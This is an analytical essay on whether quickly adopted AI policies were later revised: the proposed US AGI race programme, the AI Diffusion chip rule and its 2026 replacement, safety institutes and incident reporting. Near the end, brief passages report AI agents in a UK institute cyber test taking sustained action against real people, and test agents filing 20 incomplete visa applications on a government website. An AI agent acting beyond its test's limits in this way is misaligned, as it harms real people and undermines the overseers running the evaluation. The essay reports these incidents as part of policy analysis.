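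Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wanted the US to rely on this deterrent, keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and strengthen its own chip industry. They thought a crash programme would provoke the countermeasures it was meant to outpace.

The third step is the least certain. China might not know how close an American project was to succeeding, particularly if progress came from better algorithms, and a cyberattack might delay the work by only a few weeks. If China would sabotage a government project because of what it might produce, it could have the same motive to attack an American company with similar aims. An official race would mainly remove doubt about what the US government intended.

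Nine days after the recommendation's release, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2024) reported that the commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like" initiative to compete with China. It put the proposal alongside a call to end China's normal trade status, and the experts it cited thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. This is some evidence that China saw the proposal as directed against it, but not that China responded with a programme of its own.

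The commission described how to begin a race but not how the US should use a lead. Gwern questioned what the US would do if it won. In his scenario, the US reaches AGI a year or two ahead of China, and China's leaders then declare an emergency and start their own race. The US could try to disable the Chinese projects, offer China access to its systems, or just enjoy a short period of faster growth. The first option risks war, and the other two give up much of the advantage.

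### The case for acting without proof

Kuiken told Axios that the US should assume it might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to find out. His defence didn't depend on showing that China was ahead or even racing. DeepSeek had surprised many American observers in January 2025, two months after the report, with a model that rivalled OpenAI's at reasoning. The other commissioner in the interview, Randall Schriver, said he would worry more about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

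Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's because it holds even if nobody can tell what China is doing. It also makes it less likely that the commission was relying on secret evidence of a Chinese programme, since Kuiken wanted to act before such evidence arrived. DeepSeek's success showed that the American lead in models was smaller than many people had thought, but a strong model from a private company doesn't show that the Chinese government plans to build AGI.

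A precaution still has to be worth its risks. Let p be the probability that China will race whatever the US does, and L the loss that an American programme would prevent in that case. Let C be the harm of starting a race that would not otherwise have happened. Leaving aside the cost of the programme itself, it is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C).

If the two harms are equally large, p must be above 50%. If losing to China would be five times as bad as starting an unnecessary race, p only has to be above about 17%. People who most fear defeat therefore need much less evidence to support the programme than people who think a race could end in disaster. The commission didn't estimate p or the size of either harm.

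Each side can find support in history. Lovely compared the commission's claims to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four, while the US had dozens. The original Manhattan Project began because of fear that Germany would build a bomb, which was reasonable when nobody knew how far German scientists had got. But as Gwern noted, the project continued after it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

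Security may be the best argument for a state programme, but the commissioners didn't use it. Such a programme could give developers, from the start, the help they would probably need to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers. It could also end the race between American companies, so that a developer could fix a safety problem without worrying about losing customers in the meantime.

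These benefits depend on a design that the commission didn't propose. The managers of a programme dedicated to "racing" would be under pressure to keep going when tests gave a warning. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but mainly answered that he would rather the US had it than China. That answer doesn't address whether anyone could control AGI.

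### What followed

In early 2025 the commissioners continued to promote their report to members of Congress and officials, and also moved on to other subjects. That February Kuiken co-chaired USCC's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), on an industrial plan covering sectors such as robotics, aircraft and new materials. USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) also lists work on China's space ambitions, energy supply and control of supply chains.

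The nearest thing to the proposed programme was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to build AI for research.

| Feature | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
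|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI, ahead of China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Leadership | Left to the executive branch | Department of Energy |
| Money | New multiyear funding | Existing appropriations, unless Congress adds more |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | None in the order |
| Role of companies | Contractors in a race to AGI | Partners of the national laboratories |

The order resembles the commission's proposal mostly in the comparison with the Manhattan Project. It doesn't make AGI a goal, and it didn't give AI companies the kind of large contracts the commission had in mind, although a scientific AI system could contribute to more general ones and leading AI companies agreed to work with the department. The shared comparison doesn't show that the commission influenced the order. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had been calling AI a new Manhattan Project since early 2025,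 and his department's laboratories grew out of the original one.

In its recommendation, the commission had not anticipated how relations with China would develop. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, as the commission described in its technology chapter. The commission also noted there that China had refused to support a US-led declaration on military AI.

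The dialogue weakens the assumption that the US could only choose between racing and falling behind. If the talks produce commitments that each side can check, they would also reduce the uncertainty about China's intentions that Kuiken's argument depends on. The dialogue doesn't prove that China was never racing, though, because rivals can negotiate while they compete, as the US and the Soviet Union did when they limited some nuclear weapons while building others.

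### Whether the idea was adopted

The idea was adopted only in the sense that an official body recommended it. The recommendation gave the idea a status that essays and think-tank papers lack, and brought it to the attention of Congress and the press. But it did not bind Congress or anyone else.

Congress's inaction is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the research. Lawmakers may have doubted the evidence, disliked the cost or seen no need to subsidise companies that were already spending heavily, and they never held a vote that would show which reasons mattered. The commission's case still had clear weaknesses. Before making the recommendation, its staff could have assessed whether China was pursuing AGI, settled on one definition of AGI and estimated the programme's cost. Better research might have produced a more persuasive proposal, or led the commissioners to drop it. It could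 not have prevented a reversal, because Congress never accepted the programme.

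## The AI Diffusion rule, rescinded four months after publication

Eight weeks after the commission called for a race to AGI, the Biden administration tried to protect the US lead by limiting how much AI computing power other countries could buy. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. That May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. The formal rescission came 18 months later, in a regulation that uses other methods to address some of the same problems.

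### Country groups and caps

The US had required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and to some other countries since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended this requirement to the whole world but eased it depending on where a buyer was located and headquartered.

Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the UK and ten members of the European Union, could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle group, and each had a cap on its chip imports for 2025 to 2027.

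The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The cap therefore allowed

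790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

A government that gave the US assurances about security and export controls could double its cap from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 100,000. Because the cap limited total performance, the original cap would allow only 25,000 chips that were twice as fast as the H100.

The bureau meant the cap to let middle-group countries develop any model "short of the frontier", but 50,000 chips would at first have been enough to train a frontier model. At 40% of their full speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, more than any known model had used in training by the end of 2024. The cap would have kept a country from the frontier only if its companies couldn't pool their chips, or if leading developers kept building much larger clusters, as the bureau expected them to.

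Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said it expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall into this category. But 30 buyers using the full allowance could import 51,000 chips in a year, more than the national cap for all three years. If smugglers used some of these buyers as fronts, the cap would have done little to stop them.

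### Trusted data-centre operators

Data-centre operators approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security had their own allowances, separate from the national caps, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company approved for one country could install about 40,000 H100s there in early 2025, with the limit rising to 320,000 in 2027.

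A company from the US or a close ally could instead get one approval covering many countries. It could then place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. A US company with 1 million H100s could therefore install up to 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's own cap.

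To get approval, operators had to meet strict US government standards for cloud security, vet their staff and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. The low national caps were partly meant to push companies to seek approval.

### The control on model weights

The rule included the first US export controls on model weights, because limits on chips would achieve less if China could obtain a finished model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the US and the 18 allies. Developers could still publish open weights, and foreign customers could still use closed models over the internet.

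This threshold could rise automatically, unlike those in the 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the control exempted closed models trained with less compute than was needed to match the best openly published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. The exemption made sense because a thief gains little by stealing a closed model when a comparable open one can be downloaded. But it also meant that a new open release could exempt a closed model that was no less dangerous than before.

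### What the research had tested

In its stated reasons for the rule, the bureau relied heavily on government assessments. It cited US intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security on the danger that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. As evidence of diversion, it cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it didn't say how many.

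The design also resembles earlier work by Sastry and colleagues (some of them at GovAI) on compute governance, by Egan and Heim on customer checks, and by RAND on the security of model weights. These similarities don't prove influence, but at least one researcher, Saif Khan, wrote about chip controls at CSET before working on technology policy in Biden's White House and Commerce Department.

This research explained why governments can control chips and how companies might secure them, but it had not tested national caps on friendly countries. Whether the caps would work depended on how many chips smugglers were moving, whether China could supply the buyers that the US turned away, and how allies would react.

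Estimates of chip smuggling were very uncertain. In June 2025, a month after the Trump administration abandoned the rule, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Worldwide licensing looks out of proportion to the problem if the low figure is right, but the high figure equals several of the rule's national caps.

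The evidence about China's capacity to make AI chips was better, at least for the short term. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who ordered the bureau not to enforce the rule, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The rule would have let one trusted operator install more than that in a single country by 2027. China was therefore unlikely to fill a large gap in 2025, but the caps were set to run for two more years and could have encouraged foreign buyers to invest in Chinese alternatives.

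The bureau expected allies to accept American security conditions in return for more chips, while critics expected them to look for other suppliers. Both predictions were largely guesswork, since neither side could point to a similar scheme that had already been tried.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, said the rule would do nothing for US security and would weaken American competitiveness. It also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of Congress and foreign governments over ten months, but the public could comment only after publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security had recorded 67 comments when the period closed in May.

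Cloud companies objected mainly to the limits on where they could build. Oracle predicted that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the caps on middle-group countries, because customers who couldn't count on American chips would turn to China. Both companies wanted to sell computing services abroad, but their argument was also about security, because the US has less influence over data centres that run on Chinese hardware.

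The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU. Seventeen of its 27 members were not on the list of close allies, although goods and services move freely between them and the other ten. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. For Poland, a NATO member, the lower status was also a diplomatic slight. The bureau had chosen the close allies partly by their measures against diversion, but it gave every country in the middle group the same cap, so Poland's was no higher than that of a country with weak export controls or hardly any data centres.

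Some AI companies supported the rule, including Anthropic, which endorsed it in April 2025. Anthropic wanted a lower limit on orders that didn't need a licence, which would have narrowed the gap in the caps. It also suggested letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with the US. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, because limits on foreign buyers could hold back its competitors and leave more chips for American developers. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of smuggling as "tall tales", but the CNAS estimate suggests Nvidia was too quick to do so.

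### Rescission

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, it said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, noted that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms. The bureau didn't argue that smuggling was rare or that chips were the wrong thing to control.

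On the same day, the bureau warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export law and that supplying computing power to train Chinese models could have consequences. The 2022 and 2023 controls stayed in force. The administration planned to replace the caps with agreements negotiated country by country, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Within hours, during President Trump's visit to the Middle East, Nvidia and AMD announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia, which the rule had placed in its middle group.

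The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance because the rule stayed on the books until its formal repeal.

### Chip sales to China

The Trump administration at first tightened controls on China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. It changed course in July, and in August it agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the bureau's measure.

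The bureau put the new policy into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now reviews licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. One condition in the Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers. A company that sold 400,000 of a chip in the US could apply to send up to 200,000 to China, four times the cap that the Diffusion rule had set for Poland. This limit is a ceiling and doesn't show how many chips China received.

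This policy makes the rescission weaker evidence about how well the rule was designed. The Diffusion rule was meant to stop China from obtaining, through other countries, chips that the US would not sell it directly. Once the US was willing to sell China some of those chips, there was less reason to cap sales to countries such as Poland, however well the caps might have worked.

### The replacement of November 2026

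The replacement promised in May 2025 took effect on 19 November 2026. It "formally rescinds" the Diffusion rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls in the Cloud* (2026), and adds new controls on chips in foreign data centres. One law firm's summary, published by Legal 500, is titled *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

| Subject | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licence by destination | Worldwide, with exceptions | About 45 countries |
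| National caps | 50,000 H100s for most countries | None |
| Chinese customers renting chips abroad | Limits on training the largest models | Licence needed to supply data centres that give them more than 12 million TPP |
| Trusted operators | Approval scheme with allowances | Scheme abolished |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | Control removed |

The 12 million TPP limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than half of what one buyer could import each year under the Diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, but the new limit applies only to computing power supplied to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

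The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. All five countries were in the Diffusion rule's middle group. The Trump administration had therefore come to share two of its predecessor's concerns, smuggling through third countries and remote access to chips, but it targeted particular countries and customers.

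WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a split between agencies over this approach, since the bureau described its own rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

### Why the rule's design remains untested

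The Diffusion rule's defenders expected it to reduce smuggling, persuade foreign operators to improve their security and keep the training of the largest models in allied countries. Its critics expected lost sales and a move to Chinese suppliers. Neither prediction was tested, because companies never had to obey the rule. Even if the bureau had enforced it from 15 May, the results would have taken years to appear, because the caps covered purchases until the end of 2027.

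Before the deadline, some companies may have ordered chips early to avoid the caps, and others may have postponed data centres. But they were also responding to rapidly growing demand for AI and to the chance that a new president would drop the rule, so their orders in those four months are poor evidence of how the caps would have worked.

Later events don't show whether the rule would have worked. Continued smuggling shows that the problem persisted without the rule, but not that caps and security checks would have solved it. The Saudi chip deals show demand in the middle group, but Saudi companies might have bought as many chips through the trusted-operator scheme. A fair test would have compared smuggling, purchases of Chinese chips and data-centre security before and after enforcement, ideally in countries with different caps.

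## The cases compared, and how much a revision says about the research

The US revoked its compute threshold while the EU kept a stricter one, so the four cases take up five rows in a comparison.

| Case | Research at adoption | Weaknesses already stated | Who revised it, and why | Could better research have prevented this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, US | One paper with an example figure, one on customer checks | Rough definition; efficiency gains | President Trump, to remove burdens on innovation | Almost certainly not |
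| Compute threshold, EU | Much the same, plus data on compute trends | The same | Nobody by July 2026 | No revision to prevent |
| Responsible scaling policies | METR's proposal and early trial tests | Immature tests; pressure from rivals | Anthropic, citing unclear thresholds, unattainable security and slow regulation | In part, by showing what security was feasible |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | Findings on Chinese technology, but none on a state race to AGI | None known before release; a critic objected the same day | Nobody; Congress did not act | It might have stopped the recommendation |
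| AI Diffusion rule | Work on chip controls, but no test of caps on friendly countries | Few on record; the public saw no draft | The Trump administration, citing innovation, burdens and foreign relations | Better caps, perhaps; a longer life, probably not |

### Patterns and exceptions

A rule's known weaknesses had little effect on how long it lasted. Anderljung and colleagues' warnings about rough definitions and better algorithms applied to the EU at least as much as to the US, because the EU attached heavier duties to a lower threshold. But the EU threshold survived, because an EU law is harder to undo than an executive order.

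Adopters often kept a researcher's main proposal and dropped the precaution that came with it. Neither government used the formula that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for lowering the threshold, and Anthropic put off most of the outside checking that METR wanted. The Diffusion rule is an exception because its threshold for model weights could adjust automatically, but the US government still abandoned the rule.

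Much of the supporting research came too late to guide the decisions. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds appeared about seven months after the US order, and the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling came out a month after the Trump administration had abandoned the Diffusion rule. Responsible scaling policies are a partial exception, because Anthropic had METR's advice before it adopted one.

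Of those who revised an idea, only Anthropic cited experience of using it. Anthropic had worked under its policy for more than two years before revising it, although competition also influenced the decision. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion rule before any company had to comply. Republicans promised to repeal the Biden order in the same month that Hooker's critique appeared, so her critique is very unlikely to have prompted the promise.

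### How far a revision should change an opinion of the research

Suppose governments and companies quickly adopt 100 ideas, and the research behind half of them is sound, meaning that it reasons well from the available evidence and states its main weaknesses. Adopters later revise 60% of the ideas with sound research and 80% of the others. These numbers, like the rest in this example, are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. The chance that the research behind a revised idea was sound is then

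(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

Someone who started at 50% should therefore lower the estimate by only seven percentage points after learning of a revision. Revisions are common in both groups, so a revision alone is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

It is a better guide if the revision results from a flaw that the research failed to name. Say that this happens to 10% of the ideas with sound research, because some flaws are impossible to foresee, and to 40% of the others:

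(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

In the group of 100 ideas, these make up 25 of the 70 revisions. The other 45 have different causes, such as an election, and the research was sound in 25 of them (56%). Learning that a revision had one of these other causes should slightly improve an observer's opinion of the research, since it rules out the more damaging explanation. An observer who can't tell which explanation is true, and considers them equally likely, should put the probability that the research is sound at about 38%.

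The result also depends on the reader's initial confidence. A reader who was 80% confident in the research would drop to 75% after hearing only that someone had revised the idea, and to 50% after learning that an unspecified flaw had prompted the revision.

By this reasoning, the repeal of the US order doesn't count against the research on compute. The case of the Diffusion rule is less clear. One stated reason for withdrawing it was that it offended friendly countries, and no research had tested how those countries would react to caps. But the officials who designed the caps bear more responsibility for that gap than the researchers who wrote about chips in general.

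Responsible scaling policies come closest to the damaging case. In its proposal, METR warned about the tests and about competition, but it did not warn that protection against state attackers might be impossible, which Karnofsky already believed.

The calculation doesn't apply to the AGI programme, because nobody revised the recommendation. The commission's published evidence doesn't support the claim that China was racing to AGI, and a reader can see this without knowing what Congress did next. When the original argument is available, reading it is a better test than tracking what happened to it politically.

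### The effect of choosing contested cases

Ideas picked because critics attacked them can't show how often quick adoption leads to trouble. In the example above, the 70 revised ideas would look the same whether adopters had taken up 100 ideas or 1,000. The patterns in the table have the same limitation, since late research and ignored warnings may be just as common among ideas that lasted.

A fairer comparison would also include ideas that governments adopted about as quickly and largely kept. AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, are a good candidate because they date from the same few months as the US order and the first responsible scaling policy.

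### AI safety institutes

In November 2023 the UK government turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), it received £100 million, far more than its US and EU counterparts, and soon impressed people in the industry by hiring from leading AI companies. The US founded its own institute at about the same time.

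Research on these institutes also came late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on two analyses of their role, one by Araujo, Fort and Guest and one by Fort, both from 2024. Research can therefore come late even for ideas that didn't fail, so late research can't explain the reversals by itself.

The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* noted that the institute would not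 work on bias or freedom of speech.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a real loss. It counts two changes of mandate in 15 months and objects that the new remit leaves out the concerns of civil society groups. It also points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses to let the institute test a model before release.

But the testing of dangerous capabilities continued. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's most difficult cyberattack exercise, in a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months preparing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The network had no human defenders and the models had none of their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show how an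 attack on a well-defended company would go. The institute still considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

The institute has also had to correct its own methods. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. This episode is more relevant to the quality of the institute's work than its change of name, because the fault lay in the tests themselves.

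The US institute survived the repeal of the Biden order. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the centre still did largely the same job, testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

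In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024, continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

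The centre's position then weakened. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. That June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The centre's parent institute had only a consulting role.

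By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought the closer connection might bring more money.

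The UK therefore largely kept the idea. The US kept the testing, at least until mid-2026, but lost much of the public benefit when the centre stopped publishing. An international network of institutes has fared worse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes its coordinating role as increasingly nominal since the US withdrew from joint testing.

Survival is no clearer a sign of research quality than revision is. In the illustrative example, adopters keep 30 ideas, of which 20 have sound research behind them, so knowing only that an idea survived raises the estimated chance that its research is sound from 50% to about 67%. The institutes also had political advantages that have little to do with research. They cost governments little, companies take part voluntarily, and a government that cares about either safety or national security can use them. *Signals in the Noise* warns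 that this close relationship with industry reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement and creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an official body comes to serve the companies it monitors.

### Incident reporting

A duty to report serious incidents has also spread quickly. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system on the grounds that even a perfect safety policy can't prevent every bad outcome. Governor Newsom signed a law with such a duty three months later, and the EU AI Act already contained one. The UK still had no effective system in April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

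The Trump administration, which had repealed Biden's reporting rules, began considering a reporting requirement of its own after the incidents of 2026. In one, Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, as wanting developers to "address any harms". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The group's recommendations are due by early February 2027.

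Incident reporting is too new to count as a lasting success, but it shows how events can revive interest in a kind of rule that a government recently rejected. This is another reason not to treat a repeal as a final verdict.

### Whether speed caused the trouble

One explanation for the reversals is that officials and companies moved too fast for anyone to find the mistakes. It fits the Diffusion rule and the AGI programme fairly well. Critics raised serious objections to both almost as soon as they could read them, so even a few weeks of public comment beforehand would probably have produced the same objections.

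It fits the other cases less well. Researchers had already identified the main weaknesses of compute thresholds, and some people close to responsible scaling policies doubted the security goals. Adopters had heard these warnings, though a longer review might have given them time to act. The UK institute also began quickly and lasted.

The California case comes closest to testing whether haste led to a bad threshold. After Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, Bommasani and colleagues spent about nine months on a report. They published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments from outside experts, including Anderljung. The law that followed kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. If haste had made that number badly wrong, the extra time should have exposed the error, though they didn't set out to judge any particular bill. The slower process mostly changed what the law required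 of companies above the threshold.

Secrecy may have done more harm than speed. The Diffusion rule was hardly rushed, with ten months of consultation, but most of the people affected saw the text only when it was final. A rule can also spend months in development inside government without any independent check.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes a similar complaint about the classified tests that the White House ordered in June 2026. The NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, she writes, so no outside experts can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, should assess the evaluations. She accepts that this would take more time and resources.

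CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that August but had not released it by 10 September. Critics who haven't seen the framework can't find its flaws, however long officials spent on it.

### The costs of waiting

The opposing explanation is that quick adoption was reasonable, and later revisions were a consequence of acting under uncertainty. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They add that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

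Bommasani and colleagues develop the historical argument with the cases of smoking and the internet. Strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but cigarette packs carried no compulsory warning until 1966. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Experts called for better internet security in the 1970s, when few people used computer networks. In 1988 a single self-copying program compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time governments took security seriously, the weak design was too established to replace easily.

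These comparisons support early action less strongly than they seem to. The tobacco and oil companies concealed evidence of harm, so those cases mainly show the value of disclosure and independent research. They don't show that a government should act when nobody has the evidence. The internet is a closer match, but Bommasani and colleagues are vague about how much the delay cost. They write that the delay costs the US millions of dollars a year, then put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which in the US would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

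Their choice of historical cases also has the selection problem in reverse, because all three main cases concern dangers that turned out to be real. To learn how often early warnings deserve action, they would also need warnings that proved false and rules that did more harm than good. They do acknowledge the risks of both acting early and waiting in principle, quoting an international panel's description of an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly improve.

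Waiting sometimes produces useful evidence. In the nine months between the California veto and the panel's final report, developers published signs that their models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Lawmakers in 2025 therefore knew more about the risk than they had in 2024. No known catastrophe happened in the meantime, but that doesn't establish that the delay was safe.

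Evidence can also arrive too slowly to be useful. The UK institute spent five months building a harder cyber test, but a model solved it the first time it was used, so it could not show the limits of that model's abilities. A government that waited for such tests to measure those limits before acting could wait indefinitely.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so. They found that seven jurisdictions, including the US, the EU, the UK and China, all had substantial room to do more. Such measures need less evidence to justify them because they produce evidence and are fairly easy to undo.

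By that standard, there was a good case for acting early on the US order's reporting rules, the institutes, and the parts of responsible scaling policies that required companies to test their models and publish what they would do about the results. The Diffusion rule needed more support in advance, since its caps would have restricted friendly countries for three years and could have sent their companies to Chinese suppliers. The AGI programme needed the most support, because a race is hard to stop once a rival has joined it.
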